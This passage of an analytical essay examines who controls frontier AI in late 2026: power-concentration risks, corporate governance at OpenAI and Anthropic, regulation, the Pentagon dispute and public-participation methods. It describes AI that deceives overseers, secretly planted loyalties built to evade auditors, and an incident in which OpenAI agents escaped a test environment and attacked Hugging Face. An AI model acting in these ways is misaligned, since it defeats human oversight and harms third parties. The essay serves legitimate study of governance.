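Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In April 2025 Forethought said that such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years, and that all three of the risk factors it identified required much more capable AI than existed then. AI has improved a good deal since, so Forethought's judgements about what AI could not yet do may be out of date, especially for hacking and AI research.

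The first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army might buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis because it fears that a rival will do so first. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, might insist that the robots obey him. If the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, the robots will have no clear rule to follow when he gives an illegal order. This could happen without any engineer being a traitor. It is hard to specify what a robot should do when a head of state and a court disagree about what is legal, and people may be reluctant to let a machine decide.

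Such a ruler could later replace the supporters who helped him gain power, and break a strike by replacing the strikers. He might also need less from taxpayers. Forethought compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which often becomes less accountable to its citizens.

The full version of this scenario requires robots that can do a soldier's whole job. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. A ruler could still do a lot of damage with less automation. If a few battalions can be enough, a partly automated army can be too, and AI that can only do office work could help a government watch its opponents and prosecute them selectively.

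Secret loyalties, the second factor, could give control of an army to someone outside the chain of command. For example, a chief executive could gain that control without a human accomplice. He would replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his orders, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army would buy AI from the company, test it and find nothing wrong.

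Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that secretly building it into a prominent model would be very difficult because the work took so many people. Giving such a model secret loyalties therefore requires AI that can do a developer's research almost unaided. The loyalties must also be subtle enough to get past auditors, who may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

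The third factor, exclusive access to powerful capabilities, can arise even if no government or army uses AI. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. First, there may be fewer developers, because costs are rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of the rest, or a government could merge them. Second, fewer people within each developer may have access. Safety rules may keep most employees away from the most dangerous models, but a chief executive can demand an exemption. Automation could then replace the researchers who now need access for their work.

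The flaw-finding model is a mild example. A developer that kept it private would know how to break into systems all over the world. Developers now commonly restrict access on safety grounds, as Anthropic did when it first released Mythos 5, although giving access to a group of vetted defenders is much safer than giving it to one person. A coup by hacking would be much harder, because it would work only if the army relied widely on autonomous weapons and the attacker's AI were far better than the defenders'. A company could instead secretly build its own drone army, but only if its factories could run without human workers.

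The three factors can reinforce each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a merged American project replaces his researchers with loyal AI, uses it to plant secret loyalties in military systems, and finally surrounds the White House with robots. Scenarios with this many steps are less likely than they sound, since every step has to work. But there are several ways to reach the same outcome, and one person with a large enough lead could try more than one.

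### Training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo considers an earlier stage, when a developer has AGI and hasn't told the public. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he argues that its leaders would want to keep quiet for fear that disclosure would cause a backlash, speed up competitors or get the project shut down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He does expect them to tell the White House, because a president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

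If a few people kept control, only a few dozen would be checking whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo separates ordinary failures, which testers can find and repair, from failures that make the AI try to stop anyone noticing them. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has access to everything they use, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He points out that SpaceX's engineers understand the physics of their rockets and simulate each launch in detail, yet their Starship rockets kept blowing up. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a system will acquire in training. Kokotajlo's estimate that openness could bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower is only a guess, but even a tenfold increase would be a big improvement.

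Even if the system turned out to be safe, the result could be a political disaster, because those same few people would command it. They might mean well and still fear prosecution for the risks they had taken, so they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that one group can have it when another has lost it.

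One objection is that announcing AGI would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he changed his mind because he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and because secrecy tends to keep information from the wrong people. The Manhattan Project, for example, was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His reply depends on his guess about the rivals being right, since a company that had been going slowly might well speed up on learning that a competitor had AGI.

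Kokotajlo proposes that developers report what their best internal models can do, publish the argument that those models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He doesn't want them to publish the weights. A commenter on the essay objected that this wouldn't change who holds power, because the developer or the president would still choose the AI's goals, and no method exists for combining the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo concedes in the essay that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. He wants outsiders to be informed and heard because he hopes a society that has been warned will be harder to take over.

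### The case for fewer hands

The most concrete advantage of leaving control with a few is security. Every additional organisation that stores a model's weights gives thieves another building to break into and more employees to bribe. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others. With fifty holders, the yearly chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, compared with 1% for a single holder. The 1% is hypothetical, and real holders may share the same weaknesses, but a single leak is enough for the weights to spread, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

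This is a strong argument against having many copies, but a weaker one against many people sharing authority over one copy. Fifty organisations could oversee a model that stays in a single guarded data centre. Forethought would also vary access by capability. Several government bodies would oversee military research without sharing it widely, defenders of critical systems would get hacking tools first, and the public would usually get help with strategy. A bribed defender could still exploit a flaw instead of repairing it, so Forethought also wants several parties to monitor how defenders use the tools.

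A single project might also be more careful. When five developers are nearly level, each has reason to fear losing the lead if it spends another month on testing. A single project could pause for that month, spend more on safety and concentrate on protecting one set of weights. Forethought accepts all of this but replies that a single project would have no equals to check it. No other developer would know enough to inspect its models for secret loyalties or have AI good enough to watch them, and a hidden flaw would reach every system the government and the army used. Merging the American developers also wouldn't end a race with China. The developers could instead stay separate, which would preserve the checks, and agree to pause together, but this would work only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

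Vetoes can delay action in an emergency. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals through a flaw that the model could help repair, and ten bodies must approve its use. If each has a 90% chance of answering within a day, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Some may also delay on purpose to win a concession on something else. Bovens warns that overly strict control can produce rule-obsessed bureaucracies even when nobody is obstructive.

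The same arithmetic makes vetoes useful against a coup. If an order to attack parliament needs five approvals, and each official has an independent 20% chance of agreeing, all five will agree about one time in 3,000. Extending that protection to every decision would also delay every decision.

The sensible reply is to vary the number of approvals with the action. Forethought suggests giving humans an off-switch for autonomous weapons and requiring more approvals for larger changes to the weapons' objectives. In the hospital emergency, one duty officer could authorise the repair at once, keep a record and answer for it later. That is safe enough because the regulator and the courts would still be there to judge her if the repair went wrong. They would not be after an attack on parliament, so ordering one should need several people's consent in advance. The weak point is who declares the emergency.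 Forethought expects leaders to face the least scrutiny in a crisis, so emergency powers should expire unless someone other than the leader renews them.

### A government-led first project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. The project has to choose what principles its AI will follow, and the simplest choice gives its own board final authority. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether to share power. *AGI and World Government* calls this scenario speculative but argues that it can't be ruled out, because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be.

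If this scenario might happen, the note argues, a government-led project becomes more attractive than a private one. Corporate boards were not designed to govern a society and have not been tested at it. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if he didn't, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and more practice at governing. The note also argues that a government would probably seize a private AGI project anyway, and would do so hastily. It presents these views as tentative and says that it covers only one scenario, not everything that matters.

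The main objection is that a government-led project combines the power of AI with the power of the state. A government can inspect a company that builds AGI, arrest its managers and take it over. According to the note itself, this makes a company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, and the same constraints don't bind a project led by a government. A president already commands an army, and the first of the three risk factors would give him one that never refuses orders.

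Courts and legislatures might restrain him, but they too rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions. A better safeguard, according to the note, is to involve several governments, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. The note favours a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, like the one that first governed the satellite organisation Intelsat. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The shares would reflect size, because with one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. However, a coalition would be stronger than any single member and might control the whole supply chain for advanced chips, which would leave outsiders with little to threaten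 it with.

The note gives several reasons for not including every country. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and some potential members are less committed to democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The note adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more.

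That last comparison may be a fair rough measure of how many moral views the project would hear, but it is misleading because it makes the exclusion of most of humanity look negligible. If the coalition represented 800 million people, nine out of ten people would have no vote in what might become their government. Under the note's proposal, the project would offer non-members large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. If Kenya were a non-member, its hospitals would depend on promises from a body that they could not question or punish, and that might soon be too strong for anyone to punish.

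## Who decides today

In late 2026, a few companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI, and their charters and share structures determine who can overrule a chief executive. No coalition of democracies runs a frontier AI project, but governments can intervene, often with powers they acquired for other purposes, such as supervising charities or buying equipment for the army.

Suppose a developer has finished the flaw-finding model and its chief executive wants to start selling it next week. Who could stop the release depends a great deal on the company.

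### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company that makes its models. Since October 2025 that company has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025). The agreement also requires an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI, to verify any claim that the company has built AGI.

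Before it could restructure, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won in return for letting it proceed. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

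That committee could therefore stop the flaw-finding model, and it has used its power before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee intervened. The testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real, but the lack of resistance may mean that it asks for very little.

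One reason for doubt is that the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. If the foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for selling a dangerous model, its other directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board. The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but after ten months OpenAI hadn't named one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any staff to help them oversee the company.

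A veto over releases can't prevent harm from a model that escapes during testing, although the committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. Employees made these decisions while the model was unreleased, and the public doesn't know whether the committee heard about any of them.

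OpenAI hasn't published the contract language that defines the committee's approval right, so it is also unclear what counts as a safety decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that the company would sometimes build for customers who can pay for a new capability before it could offer it to everyone, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. That is an ordinary commercial choice for most products, but with the flaw-finding model, the order of access determines who can repair their systems before criminals attack. If OpenAI called that order a revenue decision, its directors could consider profits and the committee might have no say.

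### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest, but that the company didn't consider this enough for the problems it expected from advanced AI. Anthropic therefore set up a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trust first elected one of five directors, would eventually elect three, and received advance notice of certain important board decisions.

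The trust now has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's disclosure to investors before selling shares to the public. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic names AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, but none of the four made a career in it.

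The trust can't itself halt a release or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop next week's sale of the flaw-finding model, it would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with others who would block the sale. That is slower than a veto and might well come too late for this model. Over several years, the power to choose most of the board could matter more, because it affects every later release.

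Seven of Anthropic's founders hold separate power through a company that owns a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can direct it. If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic stop selling the flaw-finding model, and every public shareholder voted in favour, they would have at most 49.9% of the votes, and four founders could defeat them. The public would decide only if the founders couldn't reach a majority, because the special share then follows the split among ordinary shareholders.

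The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before this arrangement. The founders can keep these votes even if they give away nearly all their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If fewer than three founders remain in the voting company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins and the special share then disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them all at once (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

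Commentators disagree about who ultimately controls Anthropic. Most news reports say the trust controls the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees, who have their own class of voting share, support them. He also sees the trust as serving good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic's final safeguard depends on employees siding with the trust against the founders, and no outsider has a vote in that dispute.

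### Meta, Google and SpaceX

Control is simpler at the other large American developers. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta because he owns shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the equivalent shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. None of these companies has a foundation or trust that elects directors on the public's behalf. If Zuckerberg wanted to release the flaw-finding model, his board could advise against it, but he could replace the directors at the next election.

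Founders often keep this much control in technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed their shares in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, such companies have tended to beat comparable stocks in their first three years, by about 19 percentage points. This suggests that investors needn't lose money by giving up votes. These returns don't measure how people without shares fare, such as patients at the Kenyan hospital.

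Large technology companies also own stakes in competing AI developers. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no general vote, and before the public offering Anthropic agreed to sell another $26 billion of these shares to a group including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. Microsoft so has a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic but can't elect the directors of either. Any influence these investors have over a release must come from their contracts or the computers and chips they supply.

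### What the public can read

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus gives the public a good deal of information about the company but almost no power over it. Anyone can now read its accounts, details of its share classes and a long list of the risks it sees in its business. Anthropic also tells buyers that they will generally be unable to change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

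OpenAI hasn't published an IPO filing. It filed a draft confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in June 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported, and by December its executives were considering a listing in 2027. The public can read the attorneys general's terms, but not the board resolution that sets out the safety committee's authority. The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, the first due around the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose in this report how often the committee has intervened, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether it will keep its rights after a listing.

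That last question matters because new shareholders may press for growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. A company short of its revenue target has a stronger reason to release a valuable model early, so the committee's independence matters more.

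### Employees

Employees have few formal rights over a release, but they make many decisions before a board hears about them. An engineer on night duty may therefore have more influence over a particular failure than any trustee. At OpenAI, for example, employees decided how to test the model that later attacked Hugging Face, whether to supervise it, and when to resume the tests.

Influencing company policy is harder. Staff can object internally, resign or appeal to the public, as in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", but a letter can at most get its signatories heard. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own and that most measures for pacing development must apply industry-wide. So even if an employee persuaded her managers that development was too fast, they might say they couldn't act until competitors did.

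Resignations may influence developers more than letters do, because developers still need skilled people. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the Hugging Face attack, and the company has lost many other safety specialists. But the people who resign over safety are usually those who would have argued for caution, so a developer that loses them may become less careful. Threatening to leave works best when many people do it together and the company can't easily replace them, but they become easier to replace as AI does more of the research.

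### What governments can compel

The European Union has the broadest powers written specifically for this technology. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could take the flaw-finding model off the European market, but it couldn't stop an American company from selling it to buyers elsewhere, some of whom might use it to attack European hospitals.

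California's Senate Bill 53 lets the state compel disclosure but not approve or forbid a release. If a large developer breaks the law, for instance by departing from its own safety framework, the attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

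California's law makes AI companies keep their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI has had a detailed policy, the Preparedness Framework, since before the law. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law and with the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, calls the second document a watered-down version of the first. For example, the older policy commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while the newer one says that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers those it releases. A company may have good reasons to keep a legal document short, but California's penalties apply to the weaker framework.

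The attorneys general secured more through charity law than California did through its AI law. They obtained a committee that can halt a release because they could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court. That leverage depended on OpenAI's history as a nonprofit, so they would not have had similar leverage over Meta or SpaceX.

The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and on powers designed for other purposes. The White House Accord of September 2026, which promises external audits, is voluntary, and so is the unpublished review framework. The government can't use either to force a developer to delay a model. Export controls are much stronger, as Anthropic found in June, and the government can impose them without a new AI law.

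Some members of Congress want a more regular procedure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was new in August 2026, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reported that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also dislikes the existing arrangement, which he thinks amounts to licensing companies behind closed doors. He and Trahan agree that officials have too much hidden discretion, but disagree about whether to give them formal powers instead. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

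### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on how a government uses AI. The American military already used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in classified systems. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked Anthropic to remove from its terms the restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

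In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label ended Anthropic's own contracts and let the government forbid other contractors to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so a company that made aircraft parts might have to replace it. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed that estimate.

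#### Should a vendor be able to set limits?

The Pentagon can argue that voters elect a president and Congress to decide how to defend the country, and that nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier may forbid some lawful uses of its product, it gains some control over military policy without answering to the public. A different supplier might have worse values and forbid the army to defend an ally. On this view, people who object to surveillance or autonomous weapons should persuade Congress to ban them, which would bind every supplier equally.

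The argument is also practical, because an officer who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work when the fighting starts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that because the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a product they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it defended, so the sides disagree about what the company refused.

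Anthropic's position is easiest to defend as a refusal to take part. A doctor may decline to assist at an execution without claiming to govern the prison. The government remains free to carry out its policy with another company's model or one it builds itself. Anthropic also knows better than its customers how often its model makes mistakes, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon may kill someone. And "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit on surveillance if legislators wrote the law before a machine could read everyone's messages.

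These arguments conflict mainly over the penalty. Elected officials have a good claim to decide what the army does, but that doesn't mean a particular company must help. Anthropic has a right to refuse, and the Pentagon has no obligation to keep buying from it. But the label also affected Anthropic's business with other companies. If the government can do that to any supplier that refuses a request, only suppliers that can afford to lose much of their other business will be free to refuse.

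The argument for refusal is weaker when a product has no substitute. If only Anthropic had a model that could find software flaws, and the army needed it to defend hospitals from an attack, Anthropic's refusal would in effect decide the policy. Michael himself treated Anthropic's Mythos model separately in May because of its unusual ability to find and repair software flaws. The fewer developers there are, the harder it is for the government to go elsewhere, which is a reason to have several.

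#### What the courts have ruled

The Pentagon issued the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company in one of the cases. She found that the label was invalid under the law at issue, and that it violated the First Amendment because the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In her words, the government's decision rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

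On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for it. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchases. Anthropic argued that the act requires evidence of malice, that the Pentagon had milder options, that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the process was unfair. The majority rejected all of these arguments.

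The court's reasoning could affect many other companies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's reported refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved. The refusals make the case more specific to Anthropic, but almost every developer trains its own models and can update them, so that part of the reasoning doesn't distinguish a hostile supplier from an ordinary one.

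Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the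 court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

Meanwhile, the government has kept using Claude. The Pentagon relied on it for operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, though Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Business Today reported that Anthropic announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local agencies on 27 October. So the government considers the company too risky for its weapons suppliers but safe enough for much of its other work. That is consistent if the danger is Anthropic's restrictions on military use, but harder to explain if the danger is the company's ability to alter its models.

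Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has been able to decide for the other. Anthropic has kept its restrictions but lost military work, and the Pentagon hasn't gotten the terms it wanted, though it has kept its label on the company. The people who would be surveilled had no part in the negotiations, and Congress hasn't passed a law to settle the matter.

### Who has which degree of say

The table classifies the main actors at the end of 2026 by the four degrees of a say. It covers formal powers and leaves out private influence.

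| Actor | Being informed | Being heard | Being able to block | Being able to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most releases, prices and access rules, unless the board intervenes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, but how much it hears about incidents is unclear | Yes | Releases, through its safety committee | Who sits on the company's board |
| Anthropic's trust | Originally had advance notice of some board decisions | Yes | Only through the directors it elects | Who fills a majority of board seats |
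| Anthropic's seven founders | Yes | Yes | Most shareholder proposals | The other board seats and most shareholder votes |
| Controlling founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the board | Who sits on the board |
| Public shareholders in Anthropic | Through its filings | At shareholder meetings | Only if the founders deadlock | Only if the founders deadlock |
| Employees | About their own work | Through objections and open letters | By refusing to work; at Anthropic, also through limited votes | Many everyday safety questions |
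| European Commission | Can demand documents | Yes | Sales in the EU | Which corrective measures to require |
| California | Through required reports | Yes | No, under its AI law | Whether to seek penalties |
| US federal government | Through voluntary reviews | Yes | Exports, and use by its own contractors | What its agencies buy |
| Foreign public, such as the Kenyan hospital | Only what others publish | Only if somebody asks | No | No |

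## Ways to give outsiders a say, and what trials have found

Currently, the Kenyan hospital can give its opinion on the flaw-finding model only if somebody asks. A developer could consult outsiders by convening a panel chosen by lot, polling people online or letting them help write a model's principles. It could also let evaluators into its offices or sell shares to the public. These methods differ in who takes part, what they see, how their views produce a result and whether the developer has to act on it.

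### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot, as a court chooses a jury. They usually invite many people and then draw again from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and advocates, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model convenes 100 people, and 2% of the population works in hospitals. A purely random draw would include no hospital workers about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Organisers can prevent this by reserving seats for them. It's harder to correct for differences that organisers don't measure. For example, people who give up four weekends to discuss software security probably have more free time and more interest in politics than people who decline.

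A worldwide assembly with seats in proportion to population would have about four Americans and at most one Kenyan. Assemblies represent a cross-section of opinion well, but the people with the most to lose may be a tiny part of it. The hospital might do better to appear as a witness than to hope for a seat.

Most members won't know how the model finds flaws or how long repairs take, but experts can tell them, and expertise doesn't settle how much risk patients should bear. Bachmann and colleagues also expect public participation to need deliberation, because few of the people affected are experts in machine learning.

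The objection is stronger when the experts disagree or all work for the developer. Members also can't inspect everything themselves, because if 100 people saw a list of unrepaired flaws, any of them could leak it. They would have to trust someone who had seen the list.

Lazar and Pascal's worry that companies control the agenda applies here too. A developer that asks an assembly which hospitals should get the model first has already decided to release it. An assembly is harder to steer if it can add options, including "don't release it", or if an independent body sets its question and chooses its witnesses.

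Even a well-run assembly may change nothing, because its recommendations are usually advisory. The Democracy Levels Framework uses a scale from consultation to collective control, which helps to separate the quality of the discussion from its effect. The same 100 people could be near the bottom of the scale if the developer only listened to their views, and near the top if their vote decided whether a model was released. In between, the developer might promise either to follow their recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing.

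### Voting on statements online

Online deliberation can involve many more people for less money. In one common design, participants write short statements, such as "hospitals should get a month to install repairs before anyone else gets the model". Others agree, disagree or pass. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that several groups support.

How the software ranks statements can change which one wins. For example, a process might have 800 technology workers and 200 hospital workers. Immediate release gets support from 90% of the technology workers and 10% of the hospital workers, or 74% overall. A one-month delay gets 65% from both groups. Immediate release wins if the software ranks statements by total support, but the delay wins if it ranks them by their lowest support in any group.

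The second ranking protects the smaller group but favours vague statements. Nearly everyone would agree that "patients should be safe", but that doesn't tell the developer when to release anything. Participants who only click "agree" may never hear the best argument against their view. If anyone can join, a company or campaign can send its supporters, so even a large group of participants may not be representative.

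### Helping to write a model's principles

Some developers train their models to follow written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public participation in technology, produced a constitution with public input. OpenAI gave grants that year for experiments with democratic inputs. The Collective Intelligence Project has also tested deliberative meetings about AI, which it calls alignment assemblies.

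Public support for a principle doesn't determine how a model will behave. Suppose large majorities support both "help people protect their computers" and "never help anyone break into a system". A technician at the Kenyan hospital asks the model to write a working attack so that she can test her own network. The two principles conflict, so the model's response depends on how the developer ranks them in training. To give the public more influence over that ranking, the developer could ask people about difficult cases as well as general principles, then test whether the finished model handles those cases as they wanted.

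Developers kept control of most choices after the experiments of 2023. Bachmann and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a small number of people still make many of the important decisions in AI development. When developers draw values from the people affected, they sometimes combine those values using simple, improvised methods.

A constitution also comes into use fairly late. Bachmann and colleagues identify earlier decisions the public could take part in, including whether to build a system, which data to train it on, how to label the data and what to optimise. Later decisions include whether the system has met the conditions for release and which sources it may consult in use. If the public could only edit the constitution, it would have no influence over any of these decisions.

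### How the voting rule can decide the result

Asking everyone the same question doesn't ensure that a majority has a single answer. Suppose a 100-member assembly considers three options for the flaw-finding model and splits into three groups:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hospital workers | Vetted defenders only | Keep it private | Sell it to everyone |
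| 35 independent programmers | Sell it to everyone | Vetted defenders only | Keep it private |
| 25 sceptics | Keep it private | Sell it to everyone | Vetted defenders only |

The sceptics distrust any list of approved customers. They would prefer that the company keep the model to itself, but if it gives anyone else access, they want everyone to have it.

Majorities prefer giving vetted defenders access to the model over keeping it private (75 to 25), keeping it private over selling it to everyone (65 to 35), and selling it to everyone over giving vetted defenders access (60 to 40). The group's preferences form a cycle in which every option loses to another by a clear majority, even though each member's views are consistent.

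The organiser's choice of rule now decides the outcome:

- If the option with the most first choices wins, the model goes to vetted defenders, with 40 votes.
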